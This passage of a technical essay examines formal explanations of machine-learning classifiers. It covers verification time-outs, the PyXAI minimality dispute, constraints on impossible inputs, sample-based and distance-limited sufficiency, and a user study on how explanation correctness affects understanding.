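Suppose the checks for hair and teeth timed out for the pit viper and all the other checks finished. The final rule would have eight conditions, two of them undecided, so a user would know that a minimal rule inside it has between six and eight conditions (the true number is six). But if only the check for venom timed out, and it came before the check for the tail, the algorithm would keep venom and could then drop the tail, so the rule would be minimal despite the time-out.

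The number of checks that time out depends on the model, the solver and the time limit, so there is no typical figure for how many irrelevant conditions these rules contain. Rules for classifiers of images with hundreds of pixels could contain many.

A program can reduce the number of time-outs by trying quicker checks first. In slides for a talk on explaining neural networks, Boumazouza (2025) identifies the check as computationally expensive and arranges the options by running time:

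- An adversarial attack looks for a counterexample directly. If it finds one, the condition has to stay, but a failed attack proves nothing.
- An incomplete verifier calculates bounds on the network's output. It can prove that a condition is unnecessary, but if the bounds are too loose, the question remains open.
- A complete verifier can settle every case if it has enough time.

The program can combine these checks in any order without making the rule optimistic, as long as it removes a condition only after proving it irrelevant.

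Some methods return nothing if they run out of time, which makes their results harder to compare. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compared PyXAI with a new method based on logic programming. On random forests, PyXAI found a single contrastive explanation within the time limit in 60.8% of runs, while the new method found one in every run. But when the task was to find every contrastive explanation, PyXAI finished 42.6% of runs and the new method only 6.4%. The reported average lengths cover only completed runs, which may be the easier cases, and the two methods may have completed different runs.

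### The PyXAI dispute and what counts as one condition

PyXAI is a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its developers, Audemard and colleagues, cite the high failure rates of LIME, SHAP and Anchors as a reason to compute explanations from the model itself. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* and reported incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they analysed. Like the 2019 tests, the study distinguished insufficient explanations from those that were sufficient but not minimal.

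PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They accepted that some explanations were not sufficient and traced these to a bug in how the library handled ties in random forests with two classes. Suppose a forest has ten trees and a tie counts as a refusal. An explanation program that wrongly counts a tie as an approval will accept a rule that guarantees only five votes for approval. The rule then fails whenever the other five trees vote to refuse. The developers fixed the bug and said that such cases did not look very frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. This is compatible with finding errors on most datasets, since each dataset may have only a few.

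There were many more discrepancies over minimality, which the developers attributed to a different definition of a condition. The critics define a condition as fixing a feature at the instance's value, such as "age = 25". In PyXAI, a condition is a test that appears in the model, such as "age > 5", and one feature can have several.

Their example is a forest that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. *A* is the patient's age, and *B* is 1 if the patient has had a particular vaccine and 0 otherwise. The prediction is positive if

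$$\big(A > 5 \wedge \neg(A > 30)\big) \vee \big(A > 5 \wedge \neg B\big).$$

This gives three age groups:

| Age | Not vaccinated (*B* = 0) | Vaccinated (*B* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or under | Negative | Negative |
| Over 5, up to 30 | Positive | Positive |
| Over 30 | Positive | Negative |

The instance is an unvaccinated 25-year-old, *A* = 25 and *B* = 0, so the prediction is positive.

If conditions fix exact values, "*A* = 25" is sufficient, because 25-year-olds get a positive prediction with or without the vaccine. "*B* = 0" isn't sufficient, because an unvaccinated three-year-old gets a negative prediction. The only minimal rule is therefore "*A* = 25", and any rule that also uses *B* is redundant.

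If conditions are tests from the model, three are true of this patient: *A* > 5, *A* ≤ 30 and *B* = 0. They give two minimal rules:

- "*A* > 5 and *A* ≤ 30";
- "*A* > 5 and *B* = 0".

Both conditions in the second rule are necessary. Without *B* = 0, it would cover a vaccinated 40-year-old, and without *A* > 5, it would cover an unvaccinated three-year-old. Both people get negative predictions. But a tester who looks only at which features the rule uses will turn it into "*A* = 25 and *B* = 0" and then find that *B* is unnecessary. The vaccine condition became redundant only because the tester narrowed the age condition from everyone over five to a single age.

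In this case the supposedly redundant rule is far less restrictive than the minimal one. If ages are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and all combinations are equally likely, "*A* = 25" covers 1% of the input space, while "*A* > 5 and *B* = 0" covers 47%. The developers add that the broader rule can help a doctor find mistakes in the model. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't take the medication would see nothing wrong with "*A* = 25", but would object to "*A* > 5 and *B* = 0".

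The difference in definitions can make a minimal rule look pessimistic, but it can't account for the explanations that were not sufficient. The instance's exact values always satisfy the model's tests, so replacing the tests with those values can only make a rule narrower. Any counterexample to the narrower rule is also a counterexample to the original, so the replacement can't make a sufficient rule look optimistic.

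Whether it accounts for most of the non-minimal results is less certain. The developers say that using their definition "changes the picture a lot", but they don't give new counts. They are right that a program should be tested against the definition it was built for. They also point out that some of the critics have argued for more general explanations, including the inflated ones described earlier. Inflating "*A* = 25" gives "*A* from just over 5 to 30", which is equivalent to PyXAI's first rule. But inflation can't give the second rule, because it widens the conditions of a minimal rule without adding features. Finding the second rule would require starting with "*A* = 25 and *B* = 0", which is redundant under the exact-value definition.

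## Whether the full input space is the right standard

In the 2019 tests on boosted trees, any input could serve as a counterexample, even one that could never occur. The Anchors rule for the pit viper (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins) has both real and impossible counterexamples. One is the toad, a recorded animal. Another is a pit viper with feathers, which nobody will ever need to classify because it doesn't exist.

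### Counterexamples that can't exist

Yu and colleagues give an example based on the Adult income data. A small model predicts an income of at least $50,000 for a married man who finished high school, works in sales and appears in the census as a husband. The only minimal rule for this prediction includes his education, marital status, occupation and relationship. "Married" has to stay, because the model can change its prediction for a husband with a different marital status. But every husband is married, so only an impossible person makes that condition necessary. In the notation of *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), one can exclude such people with the constraint

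$$\text{husband} \wedge \neg\text{married} \rightarrow \bot,$$

where ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

A defender of Anchors can add that the method guarantees a certain precision only under its own sampling distribution, and never guaranteed anything about such people. Each sample takes all the values that the rule doesn't fix from a single record, so an unmarried husband can appear only if the rule fixes one of the two features and the record supplies the other.

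One reply is that classifiers do receive inputs that should be impossible, and they make predictions for them anyway. For example, people tick the wrong box, and merged databases may use different codes for marital status.

Explanation methods also depend on the model's output on inputs that never occur. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes data with two features that are always equal. The usual version of SHAP combines one record's value for the first feature with another record's value for the second, so it queries the model on inputs where the two features differ. Someone could therefore change the SHAP scores by altering the model's output only on those inputs, which never occur.

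The most important reply is that a user can't tell from a rule such as "high school, sales, husband, therefore at least $50,000" whether any inputs are excluded. If the rule is meant only for consistent census records, the user needs to know that. This is a good reason to state which inputs a rule covers, but it doesn't show that every rule must cover the whole input space.

### What happens when fewer inputs count

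Let *C* be the set of inputs that count, which must include the instance. A rule on the features *S* is sufficient within *C* if

$$\forall z \in C:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big] \rightarrow f(z) = f(x).$$

If *C* is the whole input space, this is the original definition. Suppose a tester replaces *C* with a smaller subset *C*′. A rule that is sufficient within *C* has no counterexample in *C*, so it has none in *C*′ and can't become optimistic. An optimistic rule becomes sufficient if all its counterexamples lie outside *C*′.

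The same argument applies to a rule with a condition removed. If the shorter rule was sufficient within *C*, it is also sufficient within *C*′, so a pessimistic rule stays pessimistic. A realistic rule may become pessimistic, because the counterexamples that made one of its conditions necessary may lie outside *C*′.

| Label within *C* | Possible labels within *C*′ |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | Optimistic, realistic or pessimistic |
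| Realistic | Realistic or pessimistic |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic |

For a given collection of rules, then, excluding inputs never raises the share of optimistic rules and never lowers the share of pessimistic ones. In the extreme case where only the instance itself counts, every rule is sufficient, even the empty one, so every rule with at least one condition is pessimistic.

In the Zoo example, a tester might add the constraint that no animal with a backbone has six legs. The published repair for the pit viper (no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail) then changes from realistic to pessimistic, because the backbone already rules out six legs. The Anchors rule remains optimistic under any true constraint about animals, because the toad is a real animal and no such constraint can exclude it.

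Precision doesn't follow this pattern. The rule "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs" has a precision of 75% if all combinations count equally, but only 50% if just the pit viper and the toad count.

Constraints can also produce odd explanations. Yu and colleagues describe a model with three yes/no features, *a*, *b* and *c*, that predicts 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the instance (1, 1, 0), the only minimal rule over the whole input space is "*a* = 1 and *b* = 1". If a constraint says that *a* and *b* are both 1 whenever *c* is 0, then "*c* = 0" becomes a minimal rule. A 0 counts against a prediction of 1, so this rule works only because it implies that the other two features are 1.

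### Learning constraints from data

Yu and colleagues wrote a program to find such constraints automatically. It removes the class column and treats each value of each remaining feature as a target to predict. For "married", it searches for short if-then statements that predict that value and have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if husband, then married". It skips any statement that excludes the same inputs as an earlier one, such as "if not married, then not husband".

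To check a rule, the program then asks the solver for a counterexample that also satisfies every constraint.

They tested this on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, which differed in how finely they divided numerical features into intervals. With at most five features per constraint, the program found an average of 1,964 constraints per dataset and took less than 30 seconds on most datasets. The classifiers were boosted trees (25 trees of depth 3 per class), binarized neural networks, and decision lists, which try if-then rules in order until one applies.

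The constraints made the smallest sufficient rules shorter. For boosted trees, the average length fell from 5.02 conditions to 2.84 on one version of the Adult data and from 6.04 to 4.04 on recidivism. The average hardly changed for the Lending Club loans (1.99 to 1.80), where the rules were already short.

The effect on LIME, SHAP and Anchors was much larger. The table gives the average percentage of their explanations that were sufficient, without and with the constraints.

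| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

(Yu and colleagues write that SHAP's figure rose from about 40% to about 80% on most datasets. The averages in their own table are higher.)

About two-thirds of Anchors' failures disappeared for each type of model. The objection about impossible inputs is therefore serious, and a failure rate over the whole input space can be very misleading about how a method performs on plausible inputs. But more than a quarter of Anchors' rules still failed, as did about 40% to 70% of LIME's.

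SHAP's lead is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues called an explanation correct if it was sufficient, even if it contained irrelevant conditions. They turned LIME's and SHAP's scores into rules by keeping every feature whose score favoured the prediction, whereas the 2019 test limited LIME's rules to the length of a known minimal rule. Keeping more features makes a rule more likely to be sufficient but also more likely to be pessimistic.

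The results of shortening the sufficient explanations are consistent with that. The vast majority from all three methods contained conditions that could be removed, and the excess was larger with the constraints than without them. With the constraints, the methods therefore looked much better on optimism and somewhat worse on pessimism, as the argument about smaller sets of inputs implies.

### When a learned constraint is false

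A constraint that holds for every training record may fail for new ones. When Yu and colleagues tested their constraints on held-out records, the average accuracy was about 99%. If a dataset has 2,000 constraints and each is false for 1% of new records, a new record violates 20 on average, though the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual records. A tester who enforced all 2,000 would treat any record that violates even one as impossible.

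One of their examples shows how this could hide a counterexample. A decision list predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Otherwise, it predicts a low income for any man who isn't a husband and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man whom the census lists as "not in family", the minimal rule is "separated, male, not in family". Yu and colleagues then add the constraint that every man listed as "not in family" is separated, which shortens the rule to "male, not in family".

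In the table of six people, only one man fits that description, and he is separated. The constraint is clearly false of men in general. Excluding a bachelor who lives alone does no harm, because the model predicts a low income for him too. But a census might also list a married man who lives apart from his wife as "not in family". The model would predict a high income for him, so he would be a counterexample to the shorter rule, but the constraint would exclude him.

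A missing constraint can make a reasonable rule look optimistic. A false constraint seems worse, because it can make an optimistic rule look sufficient and give the user a guarantee that doesn't hold. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a program that identifies which constraints an explanation depends on, using the usual deletion method on constraints instead of conditions. Along with the rule "male, not in family", a user would then see the assumption that all such men are separated, and could reject that assumption.

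Another option is to let users write the constraints. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a version of LIME that samples only inputs satisfying the user's constraints and measures how well the explanation matches the model on those inputs alone.

One example uses data on a bank's clients. Without constraints, the five most important features for one prediction included three about earlier contact with the client: the number of contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome. When constraints required these three features to agree about whether there had been any contact, only the time since the last contact stayed in the top five.

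Constraints written by people can also be wrong. The time since the last contact is undefined if there has been no contact, because that is how the bank records it. But the same example assumes that all students are unmarried and under 35, which isn't always true.

### Sufficiency near the instance

A tester can count only inputs close to the instance, instead of deciding which inputs are possible. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) define rules that are sufficient within a distance ε of the instance. In the notation above, *C* then contains only the inputs *z* with ‖*z* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε. The choice of *p* determines how to measure distance. With *p* = ∞, for example, no feature may change by more than ε. The neural network tests described earlier set this kind of limit on each pixel.

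This definition links explanations to adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to the instance that get a different prediction. A sufficient rule must fix enough features to exclude all such inputs, so a program that searches for adversarial examples can also check a rule, as long as it keeps the rule's features fixed.

The guarantee covers every input within the distance, including ones nobody has recorded, but none beyond it. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether small measurement errors could change a prediction. It is less useful to a borrower who wants to know whether the same rule applies to a neighbour with a very different income.

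Nearby inputs can also be impossible. Suppose distance is the number of features that change, and the limit is one. This limit allows a pit viper with feathers, which is impossible, but excludes the toad, a real animal that differs from the pit viper in five features. Under this limit, "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs" is a minimal sufficient rule for the pit viper. With a limit of two, the rule is no longer sufficient, because the tail and venom can both disappear.

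### Sufficiency over a sample of inputs

A tester can avoid impossible inputs by considering only a list of actual ones. The list can be training data, queries to the model, or both. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) presents fast algorithms for this approach, building on earlier work by Cooper and Amgoud.

In their example, there are four yes/no features, the instance is 1111, and the prediction is 1. The sample contains seven of the 16 possible inputs, four of which get a 0. The algorithm lists the features on which each of these four differs from the instance:

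| Input with prediction 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0010 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0011 | 1, 2 |
| 0110 | 1, 4 |

As with the pit viper's contrastive sets, a sufficient rule must include at least one feature from every row. The algorithm tries to delete the features in order. It removes feature 1, because every row still contains feature 2 or 4. It then keeps feature 2 to cover the third row, removes feature 3, and keeps feature 4 to cover the last row. This leaves the rule "features 2 and 4 are both 1". Feature 1 alone is also a minimal rule, because it is in every row.

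The algorithm needs no solver and no access to the model's internals. Its running time is proportional to the number of features times the number of inputs in the sample. Finding the smallest rule is still NP-hard.

The guarantee that no input breaks the rule covers only the inputs in the sample. When the example is extended to all 16 inputs, 1001 gets a 0, so the rule "feature 1 is 1" fails. The rule with features 2 and 4 still holds, but the original sample gave no way to tell which of the two rules would hold. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves call such explanations "optimistic", because a larger sample can make them fail but can never make one of their conditions unnecessary.

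Features with rare values are a particular problem when rules are checked only against recorded data. The Zoo data, for example, include each animal's name. If only one record is named "pit viper", the rule "the name is pit viper, therefore reptile" is sufficient and minimal over the recorded animals, even though the model doesn't use the name. In loan data, an exact income that only one borrower has could produce an equally useless rule.

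Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, also count only recorded inputs, but to find rules that contradict each other. Two rules with different predictions conflict if enough of an instance's nearest neighbours in the data satisfy both. They want to avoid "phantom conflicts in empty regions", which a solver would report. When they find a conflict, they may add a condition to an overly general rule. This reduced their measure of conflict by an average of 10.58% across datasets. The added condition may make the rule less optimistic, but it comes from the records on which the rules disagree, so it can't guarantee that the rule holds for other inputs.

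### Whether a rule with exceptions tells the user anything

Another objection is that a rule can be logically correct without being useful. Günther and colleagues examine mathematically what one can learn about the model from an explanation, beyond the prediction itself.

Suppose the user already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees. The prediction for the instance narrows these down to a set *F*ₚ of functions that make the same prediction. The explanation narrows them down further to a set *F*ₑ, for which the explanation is also valid. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if *F*ₑ is less complex than *F*ₚ. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

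$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(z_i)\Big].$$

Here the *zᵢ* are *n* randomly drawn inputs, and each label σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A set of functions that can match any labels has high complexity.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, a rule with a precision below 1 is provably not informative, however high its precision. Suppose a rule is right 99% of the time and someone picks 1,000 inputs that satisfy it. A deep enough tree can have a different prediction from the rule's on all 1,000, with each input in its own tiny leaf. These leaves can be small enough to barely affect the precision, and the tree's other predictions can be chosen to keep it at exactly 99%. Knowing the rule therefore doesn't exclude any pattern of predictions on those 1,000 inputs. A rule with a precision of 1 is informative if it covers a region with positive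 probability, because the model can't give inputs in that region a different prediction (except on a set with probability zero).

This gives some support to the strict definition of "optimistic", under which a single exception makes an explanation optimistic. A sufficient rule has a precision of 1 under any distribution, so it is informative if its coverage is positive. Adding irrelevant conditions doesn't change this unless they reduce the coverage to zero. In this theory, exceptions can therefore make a rule uninformative even when irrelevant conditions wouldn't. However, the result doesn't apply to a rule that fixes a continuous feature at an exact value, such as an income of $41,237.50, because that value has zero probability. The rule would need a range instead, like those in inflated explanations.

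But a rule that is "uninformative" in this technical sense can still be useful. If a new case comes from the distribution used to measure precision and satisfies a rule that is 99% precise, someone who follows the rule has a 99% chance of predicting the model's output correctly. The theorem concerns what the rule guarantees about a set of inputs when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. If the user knows that the tree has a limited depth, even a rule with exceptions is informative when *n* is large enough.

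Günther and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for audits under the EU's AI Act. Their conclusion seems too strong in general, because a precision of 99% is itself tangible information. It is more persuasive for audits, where an adversarial developer might have arranged for the exceptions to fall on the cases that matter most.

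### Whether people understand more from correct explanations

Students in the 2018 study of Anchors used its rules to predict a model's behaviour on census data very well, although most of Anchors' rules for the Adult data were optimistic in the 2019 tests. The models weren't the same, but the contrast suggests that people can use a rule successfully on ordinary cases even if it has counterexamples somewhere in the input space.

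Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much an explanation's accuracy matters to people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 participants curves with 200 points each and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or B. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that covered 15% of its length, hidden among random ups and downs. A heatmap highlighted the part of each curve that had supposedly determined the AI's decision.

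One group saw the heatmap in the right place, while the other three saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. Each participant had 20 practice curves with feedback, then 20 test curves without it. Guessing would give an average score of 50%.

| Overlap | Participants | Average score | Described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
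| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues ruled out a loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, perhaps because most people were already close to guessing.

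Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With perfectly placed heatmaps (the 100% group), 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, but many others did little better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Participants also often didn't notice when an explanation hadn't helped them. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

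So accuracy matters to people, but a correct explanation isn't enough by itself. It's unclear how far this applies to rules, because the heatmap marked only where to look, not what to look for, whereas a rule states its conditions and the prediction. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

The heatmap study also doesn't show whether one fault or both caused the lower scores, because shifting the heatmap always introduces both. The shifted heatmap leaves out part of the region that matters, as an optimistic rule leaves out a necessary condition, and highlights an equally large region that doesn't matter, like the irrelevant conditions in a pessimistic rule.

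The earlier studies that Baer and colleagues review don't settle this either. Three compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, and measured how well people did a task with an AI's help rather than how well they understood the AI. Three others compared existing explanation methods, which also differed in appearance and complexity. To separate the two faults, an experiment could show one group heatmaps that cover the whole peak and some irrelevant points around it, and show another group heatmaps that cover part of the peak and nothing else.
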